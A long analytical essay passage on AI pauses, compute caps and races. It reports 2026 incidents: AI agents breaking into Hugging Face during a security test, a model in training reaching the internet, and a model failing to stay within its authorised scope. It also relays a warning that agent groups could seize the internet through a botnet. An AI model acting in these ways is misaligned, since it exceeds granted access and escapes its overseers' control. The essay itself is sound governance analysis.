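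A limit would probably also slow the research that makes it less effective. Some improvements help mainly at large scale. In one study that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study attributes most of the progress it examined to two changes of this sort and estimates a yearly gain of only 2.23×, at which rate the limit would last 5.7 years. But it extrapolated from tiny experiments across five orders of magnitude. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Ho notes that AI companies use most of theirs for experiments, so a cap on total chips would hamper research more than a cap on single training runs.

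A slowdown of this kind can matter more than the starting rate. Suppose efficiency triples in the first year, and each later year brings three quarters as many doublings as the year before. The total gain then approaches but never exceeds

$$3^{1+0.75+0.75^2+\cdots}=3^4=81$$

and the capability stays out of reach for good. If each year instead brings four fifths as many doublings as the last, the limit gives way after about eight years. If the first year's gain is sixfold, it gives way in under four years even with the faster slowdown. Nobody knows how quickly research would slow. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, which researchers could perhaps keep improving with less computation, and AI systems that do research could speed things up again.

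Governments could also lower the cap as methods improve. To offset a threefold annual gain, they would have to cut it by two thirds every year, and they would soon have to enforce it far beyond the giant data centres that make the first cap easy to monitor.

A halt of one or two years, like the one Buterin wanted to have available, looks more feasible. The effect of a 99 percent cut in computing power, the factor of 100 in the table, would last two years at a yearly gain of 10× and just over one year even at 60×. The effect of a 90 percent cut would last half as long.

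## Pauses, refusals and calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

A halt of a year or two might hold even if methods kept improving quickly. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a halt of at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI developers not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 during that time. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

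No leading developer announced a pause. Google was training Gemini, Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, and Musk launched his own AI company that month. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early version of the letter, not to commit to a pause. Rivals were trying to catch up with GPT-4, but none released a clearly better model until about a year after its launch, so from outside the period looked a little like a pause. A lull in releases is poor evidence of restraint unless a company says it has stopped and others can check.

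Governments did not impose a moratorium either. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not restrict those runs, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

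Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the 2023 letter's call for a pause came too early because nobody could say then how to use the extra time. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The condition on option value applies again here, since waiting is worth little if people learn nothing meanwhile. But Amodei considers only what AI researchers could have learned. Legislators also needed time, and they could have drafted a law on inspections without a better model.

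In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and tens of thousands of others signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. This demand is stronger than the 2023 one because it has no end date. It is also easier to evade, since a company can always say that its next model is not yet superintelligence.

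### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Both letters asked companies to stop when outsiders thought they should. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, instead committed the company to pause training more capable models whenever it judged that its safeguards had fallen behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

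As in the two-state example, Anthropic would race because it expected its rivals to. The reasoning is coherent, but every company can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop even if all would prefer a joint halt. The condition about a lead makes this more likely, because four American companies were within about seven weeks of each other that April and hardly any company could have claimed a significant lead.

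Within six months, companies had begun to stop. If they hadn't, the earlier events would have been strong evidence that competition makes stopping impossible.

### The stoppages of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security* linked the slowdown to the hack. Anthropic had found less severe incidents in its own security tests and also halted some work.

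The mood changed enough that Siegler (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admits the comparison is imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. In a real race, every driver can see the flag and officials punish anyone who ignores it. xAI and Meta both released new models that August.

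The table lists the main stoppages of the year.

| When | What stopped | Trigger | Length | What rivals did | Did work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | xAI and Meta released models | Yes; GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
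| Summer | Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations and its riskier training environments | Incidents during its own security tests | Several weeks for the environments | OpenAI restarted its largest run | Yes for the environments; unclear for the evaluations |
| By mid-September | Meta: the launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models | Unclear |
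| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, without live internet access |
| October | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved this version | Anthropic and Google kept their new models on offer | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 by late November |
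| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship model | No incident; a stricter safety standard | At least six weeks | OpenAI had just released two models | Planned for January |

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after its September pause and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" (inference means running a model). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences and repaired the weaknesses they found.

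For more than three weeks, the public did not know that the pause had ended. A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have had no announcement showing that OpenAI had restarted. This makes a joint halt harder in practice, but companies could fix the problem fairly easily by announcing restarts as promptly as they announce stops.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, even after the pause, OpenAI intends to keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online. This restriction changes how a company builds advanced AI more than when it arrives, so it is mainly evidence against the claim that the technology's form is fixed. In a pilot review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's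 internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. It also says that the company's new requirements slow the pace of releases, but not by how much. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and a sister model, Sol 6.2, by late November. Customers who had expected a new Astra in October therefore got one perhaps a month or two late. Shelving one version and soon releasing its successor is what one would expect on the inevitability view.

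Anthropic's delay is the most informative case. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also began a trial rule that bars each new model, for 14 days after training, from research on making its successor more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were moving. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

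In its study of resisted temptations, AI Impacts counted only cases where people held back for fear of harm to others. OpenAI's pauses are ambiguous by that standard, because a company whose systems have just broken into someone else's would have reason to stop even if it worried only about lawsuits and regulators. Anthropic's delay didn't follow a break-in, so self-protection explains less of it.

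Anthropic may have had commercial reasons for the delay, however. It had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before announcing the delay. UA.News' Chinese edition cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks slower development suits the leading companies because each more capable model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, although the company also joined a major share index and received a broker's recommendation that day. Investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster. If a six-week delay costs a company little, slowing down is easier than the inevitability view suggests, but the delay is also weak evidence of what the company would do if the cost were high.

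### Calls for a joint slowdown

Employees of the leading AI companies circulated an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. *We Should Slow Down*, a post whose writer regretted not signing the letter, says companies might not slow down even if their staff want them to, because the two leading companies compete for the same market and have debts to pay. It concludes that there is "no mechanism to 'slow down' except government". The post also praises developers of open-weight models, and its writer looks forward to everyone running AI on their own hardware. That conflicts with relying on government for a slowdown, because a government can order two companies to slow down but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

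Amodei adopted the letter's phrase on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

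His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints he had in mind, at which a model that reached a set capability level could advance only with evidence that it was safe. He did not ask anyone to halt training altogether.

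The replies were divided. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own delay, ETV Bharat reported. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, also disagreed. President Trump rejected new guardrails and vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

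The same day, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, the White House had announced a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other, and a dialogue on advanced AI. Neither agreement requires anyone to slow down. They could still make a later slowdown easier, because auditors can check whether a company has stopped and the channel can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But both fall well short of what the two-state example requires, which is that each side can tell whether the other is racing.

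Antitrust law may be one reason companies have paused separately rather than together. If competitors agree to sell less or develop more slowly, a court may treat them as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A company that wanted to coordinate might have been advised not to, so separate pauses are weaker evidence of selfishness than they seem.

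By late November the companies were proposing binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, let regulators hold back models that lack adequate safeguards, and limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Under that last rule, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. If the company produced a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of this work for about half of each cycle, compared with about 8 percent under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. The company could still use the previous model during the wait, so either rule would delay progress by less than the length of the wait.

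Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has long warned about AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the claim about safety more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also objects that a company racing to lead on safety is also racing to build superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both races. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. His claim that Anthropic still reduces the total risk depends on how much rivals copy its safety practices compared with how much they speed up, and he gives no measurement of either.

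OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also say that the September pause did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position and that the company paused without knowing what standards its rivals followed. According to UA.News, OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control, but does not say what role governments should have or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

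Leading developers rarely say that they might choose not to build the technology that is their main goal. The statement contradicts the idea that everyone able to build a decisive technology regards it as irresistible. But it is only a statement, and the company continues to train more capable models. It also has the same weakness as the pledge Anthropic withdrew.

### A common measure of progress

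Companies that want to limit their progress together need to agree on how to measure it. A cap on computation wears away as methods improve, so OpenAI has suggested measuring the result instead. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the average loss over $N$ tokens is

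$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and the perplexity is $e^L$. Lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which makes it as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 2.5 tokens. OpenAI says that powerful abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8, or 2.2 tokens.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes how such a limit would work. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

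A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a cap on computation, because a more efficient method lowers the loss and so brings a company closer to the limit. But the loss also depends on the text, and companies use different test sets, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss is also a poor measure of abilities that a model gains in later training. Publishing it may add to the pressure to race. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams took more risks when they knew how close their rivals were. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

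The figures also suggest there is little time to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 produced its mathematical breakthroughs. Getting from there to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the 2026 rate.

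### Whether the pauses slowed measured progress

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly above the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the trend since 2024. The August pauses evidently did not slow progress below its usual rate.

The pauses were too short to have a clear effect on the index. If OpenAI had released Astra two weeks earlier, without its pause, the rate would have been 16.4 points a year instead of 15.8, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the trend. At 16 points a year, the index rises about 0.6 points in two weeks, about 0.5 in the 11 days of the September pause, and about 1.8 in the six weeks of Anthropic's delay. Different editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on a single model. The comparison also ends with Astra,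 before the September pause and Anthropic's delay. The index is therefore consistent both with pauses that had no effect and with pauses that delayed everything by their full length.

The loss figures cannot settle the question either, because they measure pretraining, which may never have stopped. In its account of what it restarted in October, OpenAI mentions only reinforcement learning and internal use.

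Some evidence suggests slower progress in those months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. From June to October, the length of task that its AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts had implied. Both of OpenAI's training pauses fell within that period and may have contributed, but together they lasted about 25 days out of roughly four months. Naam attributes the slower growth to real work being much messier than the tests on which the forecasts rest, which is a simpler explanation and would apply without any pause.

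The cause of the recent acceleration matters more than the size of these small effects, because it determines which kind of pause would work. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in previous years. METR's researchers estimate that using AI in research could account for about 80 percent of this acceleration. If they are right, a rule that keeps new models out of capabilities research would curb the main source of the acceleration.

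Two writers on the forum LessWrong offer less dramatic explanations. One, the blogger nostalgebraist, compares each company's own scores on Epoch's index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI research assistants were driving a general acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again, but the index shows only one doubling for each company. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later.

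gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes a similar argument about OpenAI's falling loss. OpenAI reportedly had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have considered it. OpenAI's own explanation is closer to gw's than to Amodei's, since it attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

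If gw is right, progress built up during a stall in large training runs and arrived in a burst when the stall ended, so a planned pause could have the same effect. Anthropic's delay could partly work this way, since its smaller research projects continue and the January run can use whatever they discover. To prevent such a burst, a pause would have to cover research as well as large runs, which would be harder to monitor and much more demanding for the people involved.

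### Two readings of the record

A supporter of the shaping view can point out that companies stop when they see danger. OpenAI paused training twice in two months and withheld a finished model, and Anthropic delayed its next model though no incident forced it to. Both did this while spending enormous sums and with rivals close behind. Vinge thought the advantage of each step would be too compelling for anyone to forgo, but these companies did forgo one, if only for a while.

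A defender of the inevitability view can reply that the companies stopped only briefly and alone. Anthropic and Google both presented new models during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Even Anthropic's planned six-week delay is slightly shorter than the seven weeks that separated the four leading American models in April. That may be a coincidence, but one would also expect it if companies paused only for as long as they could without falling behind.

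Both descriptions are accurate. The pauses weaken the claim that competition rules out any voluntary delay, but they barely affect the case for early arrival, because a few weeks make almost no difference to when advanced AI appears. They also provide little evidence of what the strongest feasible effort could achieve, which is the test for inevitability, because no government ordered any of them or required rivals to match them.

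The kind of danger also matters. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, a problem engineers could repair in days. Similarly, the biologists who paused before Asilomar could return to work once they had agreed on precautions. Nobody yet knows what a company would do about a danger it could not repair, when stopping might mean giving up its lead for years.

Anthropic's delay may provide some evidence soon. Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. If the extension lasted several months while OpenAI and Google kept releasing models, it would be much harder to explain as a pause that put the company at little disadvantage.

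## What people believe about inevitability, and what the belief does

Whether Anthropic extends its delay will depend partly on what its leaders expect OpenAI and Google to do in the meantime. A company that expects its rivals to race has a reason to race too. If enough companies and governments believe advanced AI is inevitable, they could bring it about by acting on that belief.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

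Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, sort writers on AI into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form. Transformationalists expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, while skeptics doubt that AI can or will do so. Strong transformationalists are certain of the change. They include Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny" and expects it in the mid-2040s. Bostrom is a weak transformationalist because he calls the transformation likely rather than certain. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but they project different curves. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

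The camps disagree about whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how much history a forecaster should draw on, and whether new ideas will come fast enough to overcome bottlenecks in progress. Fisher and Severini think science can't settle any of these questions. Past forecasts are a reason for modesty. Starting from the growth of coal output, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a skeptic, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72 percent. US internet use is now around 92 percent.

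The question about bottlenecks is more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep discoveries coming at the same rate, research effort would have to double in that time, or grow by about 5.5 percent a year. The number of human researchers can't grow like that forever, but AI systems that do research might make up the difference, and people can measure how well they do it.

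Fisher and Severini ask whether AI will transform society, whereas the inevitability and shaping views disagree about whether people could prevent it. These questions are separate, since someone can believe both that superintelligence would change everything and that a treaty could stop it. The Knight Institute's essay on AI as a normal technology comes close to the opposite view, that new methods will keep arriving but change society slowly.

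Close reading of this kind can show which assumptions an argument needs and where a writer got them. For example, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* but relied on surveys of AI experts, many of whom may have absorbed those arguments. Fisher and Severini note that one survey had a response rate of 31 percent, and that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. These problems are a good reason to trust the surveys less, but they don't show that the respondents were wrong. Reading the books of a dozen prominent writers also can't show how common a view is or what it makes people do.

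Their most important claim is that belief in coming AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across many tasks) puts states and companies under immense pressure to be first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors "have come to believe it is so". This is plausible, but testing it requires evidence about how states and companies behave.

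### What the public and researchers want

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The table below draws on Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Balara (2025) reports the Fox News poll, and Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* report the Harris poll.

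| Poll | Date and respondents | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | May 2026, Americans | What they think of the pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
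| Ipsos, in Public Citizen | March 2026, Americans | Whether AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025, registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Harris, in Axios and The Daily Beast | May 2025, Americans | Getting AI right even if it is slower, or speeding up breakthroughs even at the price of mistakes | 77% getting it right, 23% speed |
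| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, in Public Citizen | August 2023, voters | Whether they prefer slowing AI development | 72% prefer slowing |

The two largest majorities come from questions that made people choose between care and speed, and few people would favor an option associated with mistakes. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose polls that help its case. But Pew also found a clear majority with a neutral question, and most voters in the Fox poll rejected speed even though the question gave them a strong reason to prefer it. In the Harris poll, support for going slower ranged from 63 percent of millennials to 91 percent of baby boomers.

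None of these questions was about whether slowing down is possible. Someone might say AI is moving too quickly because they think nobody can stop it. The answers are still relevant to inevitability, because what a democratic government can do depends partly on what voters will support. But they don't show how much voters would give up for slower progress, and voters in the Fox poll disagreed about who should regulate AI.

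AI researchers are more evenly divided. In late 2023, Grace's group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower speed, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Like the public polls, this question measured what people wanted, not what they thought possible. They also answered before most of the progress and all the pauses of 2026.

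### Why an arrival date is not a verdict on inevitability

Respondents to the same survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, which a worldwide halt to AI research would arguably violate. The forecast is therefore mostly about P₀, the chance of arrival on the present course, although people often quote such dates as evidence that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does.

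A forecast without such an assumption combines two possibilities. If w is the chance that the world makes the strongest feasible effort at prevention, the forecast F for some date is

$$F = wP_1 + (1-w)P_0$$

Suppose two forecasters both give advanced AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040. One thinks the chance is 60 percent whatever governments do, so the ratio I = P₁/P₀ is 1. The other puts it at 65 percent without a serious effort to prevent it and 15 percent with one, and gives such an effort only a 10 percent chance. Her overall forecast is also 60 percent, but her I is about 0.23. She thinks a serious effort would probably work, and she expects advanced AI because she doesn't expect people to make that effort.

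Asking forecasters for the chance of arrival if governments sign a treaty would help, but the answers could mislead in another way, because governments are more likely to sign when the technology looks close. In an invented example, AI is equally likely to be near or far off. If it is near, it has a 90 percent chance of arriving by the chosen date without a treaty and 30 percent with one. If it is far off, the chances are 10 and 2 percent. Averaged over both cases, a treaty cuts the chance from 50 to 16 percent, so I is 0.32. But suppose governments sign 40 percent of the time when AI is near and only 5 percent when it is far off. Then the chance of arrival is 27 percent in cases where governments sign and 41 percent where they don't, a ratio of 0.66. The treaty looks much weaker than it is because most treaties are signed when AI is near. It would be better to ask forecasters for the chance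 of arrival if a treaty were imposed on the world as it is now.

Forecasters rarely publish both numbers. Some claims about export controls do name a policy, such as Anthropic's estimate of the lead that America and its allies could gain from stricter enforcement. But that is a forecast of how far China would lag, not of when somebody would build advanced AI.

### How people respond to what they think is certain

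Belief in inevitability might also change what people want. In surveys going back to 1960, people have tended to rate events they consider more likely as more desirable, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. These correlations don't show whether people expect what they want (wishful thinking) or come to want what they expect (rationalisation).

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, separated the two by changing people's expectations. Just before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different impressions of how likely Al Gore and George W. Bush were to win, then asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans rated each candidate, including the one they opposed, as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win. A second study asked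 203 students about a large or small rise or cut in tuition fees, which was described as having a low, medium or high likelihood. The students also found a change more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if it was unwelcome, but only if they cared about it.

These samples were small. The fee study had 12 combinations of size, direction and likelihood, so if each student saw one, there were about 17 students per combination. The participants also had almost no influence over either outcome. A voter hearing about AI has similarly little influence, but a minister or an engineer at a leading laboratory has more.

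The psychologist Kristin Laurin later studied how people respond when an expected change takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, in which San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians a smoking ban, and Americans Donald Trump's presidency. They did so more in the days just after each change took effect than in the days before. People already knew each change was coming, so expecting it evidently hadn't had the full effect. If people respond to AI the same way, its arrival would increase their acceptance of it more than announcements that it is unavoidable.

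People who face losing a freedom can instead value it more and resist the loss, which psychologists call reactance. Experiments suggest that people tend to rationalise a restriction that looks final but react against one they might still escape. The public could therefore oppose advanced AI more if told that it is very likely, and less if told that it is certain.

Surveys about AI do not show people simply rationalising what they expect by coming to welcome it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people how likely and how welcome various outcomes would be in ten years, on scales where zero is neutral and 100 percent is the maximum. Criminal misuse of AI scored 68 percent for likelihood and minus 66 percent for welcome, making it the least welcome outcome. AI that supervises people's private lives scored 56 percent and minus 51 percent. *Reduced AI Acceptance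 After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey and found that acceptance had fallen as AI became more common. Neither survey varied how inevitable AI seemed, so acceptance might have fallen further without rationalisation. The second survey's framing may also have led respondents to think of familiar technologies rather than more advanced AI.

A related 2005 study by Kay and other colleagues, on why people defend existing social arrangements, failed to replicate in Japan. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two preregistered experiments that found none of the predicted effects. The failure is a reason for caution about the theory that the 2005 study shares with the election and fee studies, although the 2005 study tested a different effect and Japan may differ from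 North America.

Researchers could test this directly by giving half of a random sample an article that describes advanced AI as unavoidable and the other half one that describes it as a choice, then measuring support for a halt. If about half of people support a halt, the test would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points, far more than either of the 2002 studies had. The test would cost little compared with what companies spend on lobbying. Running it on officials and AI engineers would be harder but more informative.

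### Races that one side imagined

Beliefs about rivals have clearer effects than beliefs about technology in general. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the dangers of both a real AI race and the story that there is one. They warn that racing could encourage people to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. A country that thinks it is behind has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how intense competition can push states to deploy a technology before the early, most error-prone period is over.

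The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany, but Germany soon dropped out. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Germany decided that same month not to attempt a large programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers.

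The Americans could not have known this in 1942, and their fear was reasonable. The lack of change as evidence came in is harder to defend. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, replied that he couldn't rely on negative evidence while any doubt remained. By June 1944 the Secretary of War was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense, and in November an Allied team that had inspected captured laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb.

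Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, then left Los Alamos. According to the introduction to *Rotblat Account*, he left because a deterrent to a German bomb was no longer needed. Almost everyone else stayed. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalled that some colleagues, having gone so far, wanted to see whether their calculations worked in practice and thought they might leave after the test. The war with Japan gave others a new reason to continue. By then the project had the kind of momentum that Hughes described, and it could continue without the belief that had started it.

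*Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of Germany brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. The decade is a guess, and a Soviet or British project might have made the delay shorter. But fear of Germany probably did speed up the bomb, which weakens the claim that it was bound to arrive early, though not the claim that somebody would eventually have built one.

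The Cold War produced a similar mistake. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about 40. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later wrote that his fear had rested on an illusion. The essay's cases were chosen because they were mistaken races, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. The essay also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when they took four.

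Some critics think the United States is making the same mistake about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that China's government is not racing towards AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and aims to spread AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power into a single project, which a serious state-led attempt would require.

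This evidence makes a Chinese government sprint look unlikely, at least up to the spring of 2026. A government can leave a secret programme out of its published plans, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, but a large AI project would need chips and power stations, which are harder to conceal. Several Chinese companies, however, say they want to build AGI, and their models trail the American ones by only months. A halt would have to bind those companies too, even if their government isn't racing.

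### How the belief could make itself true

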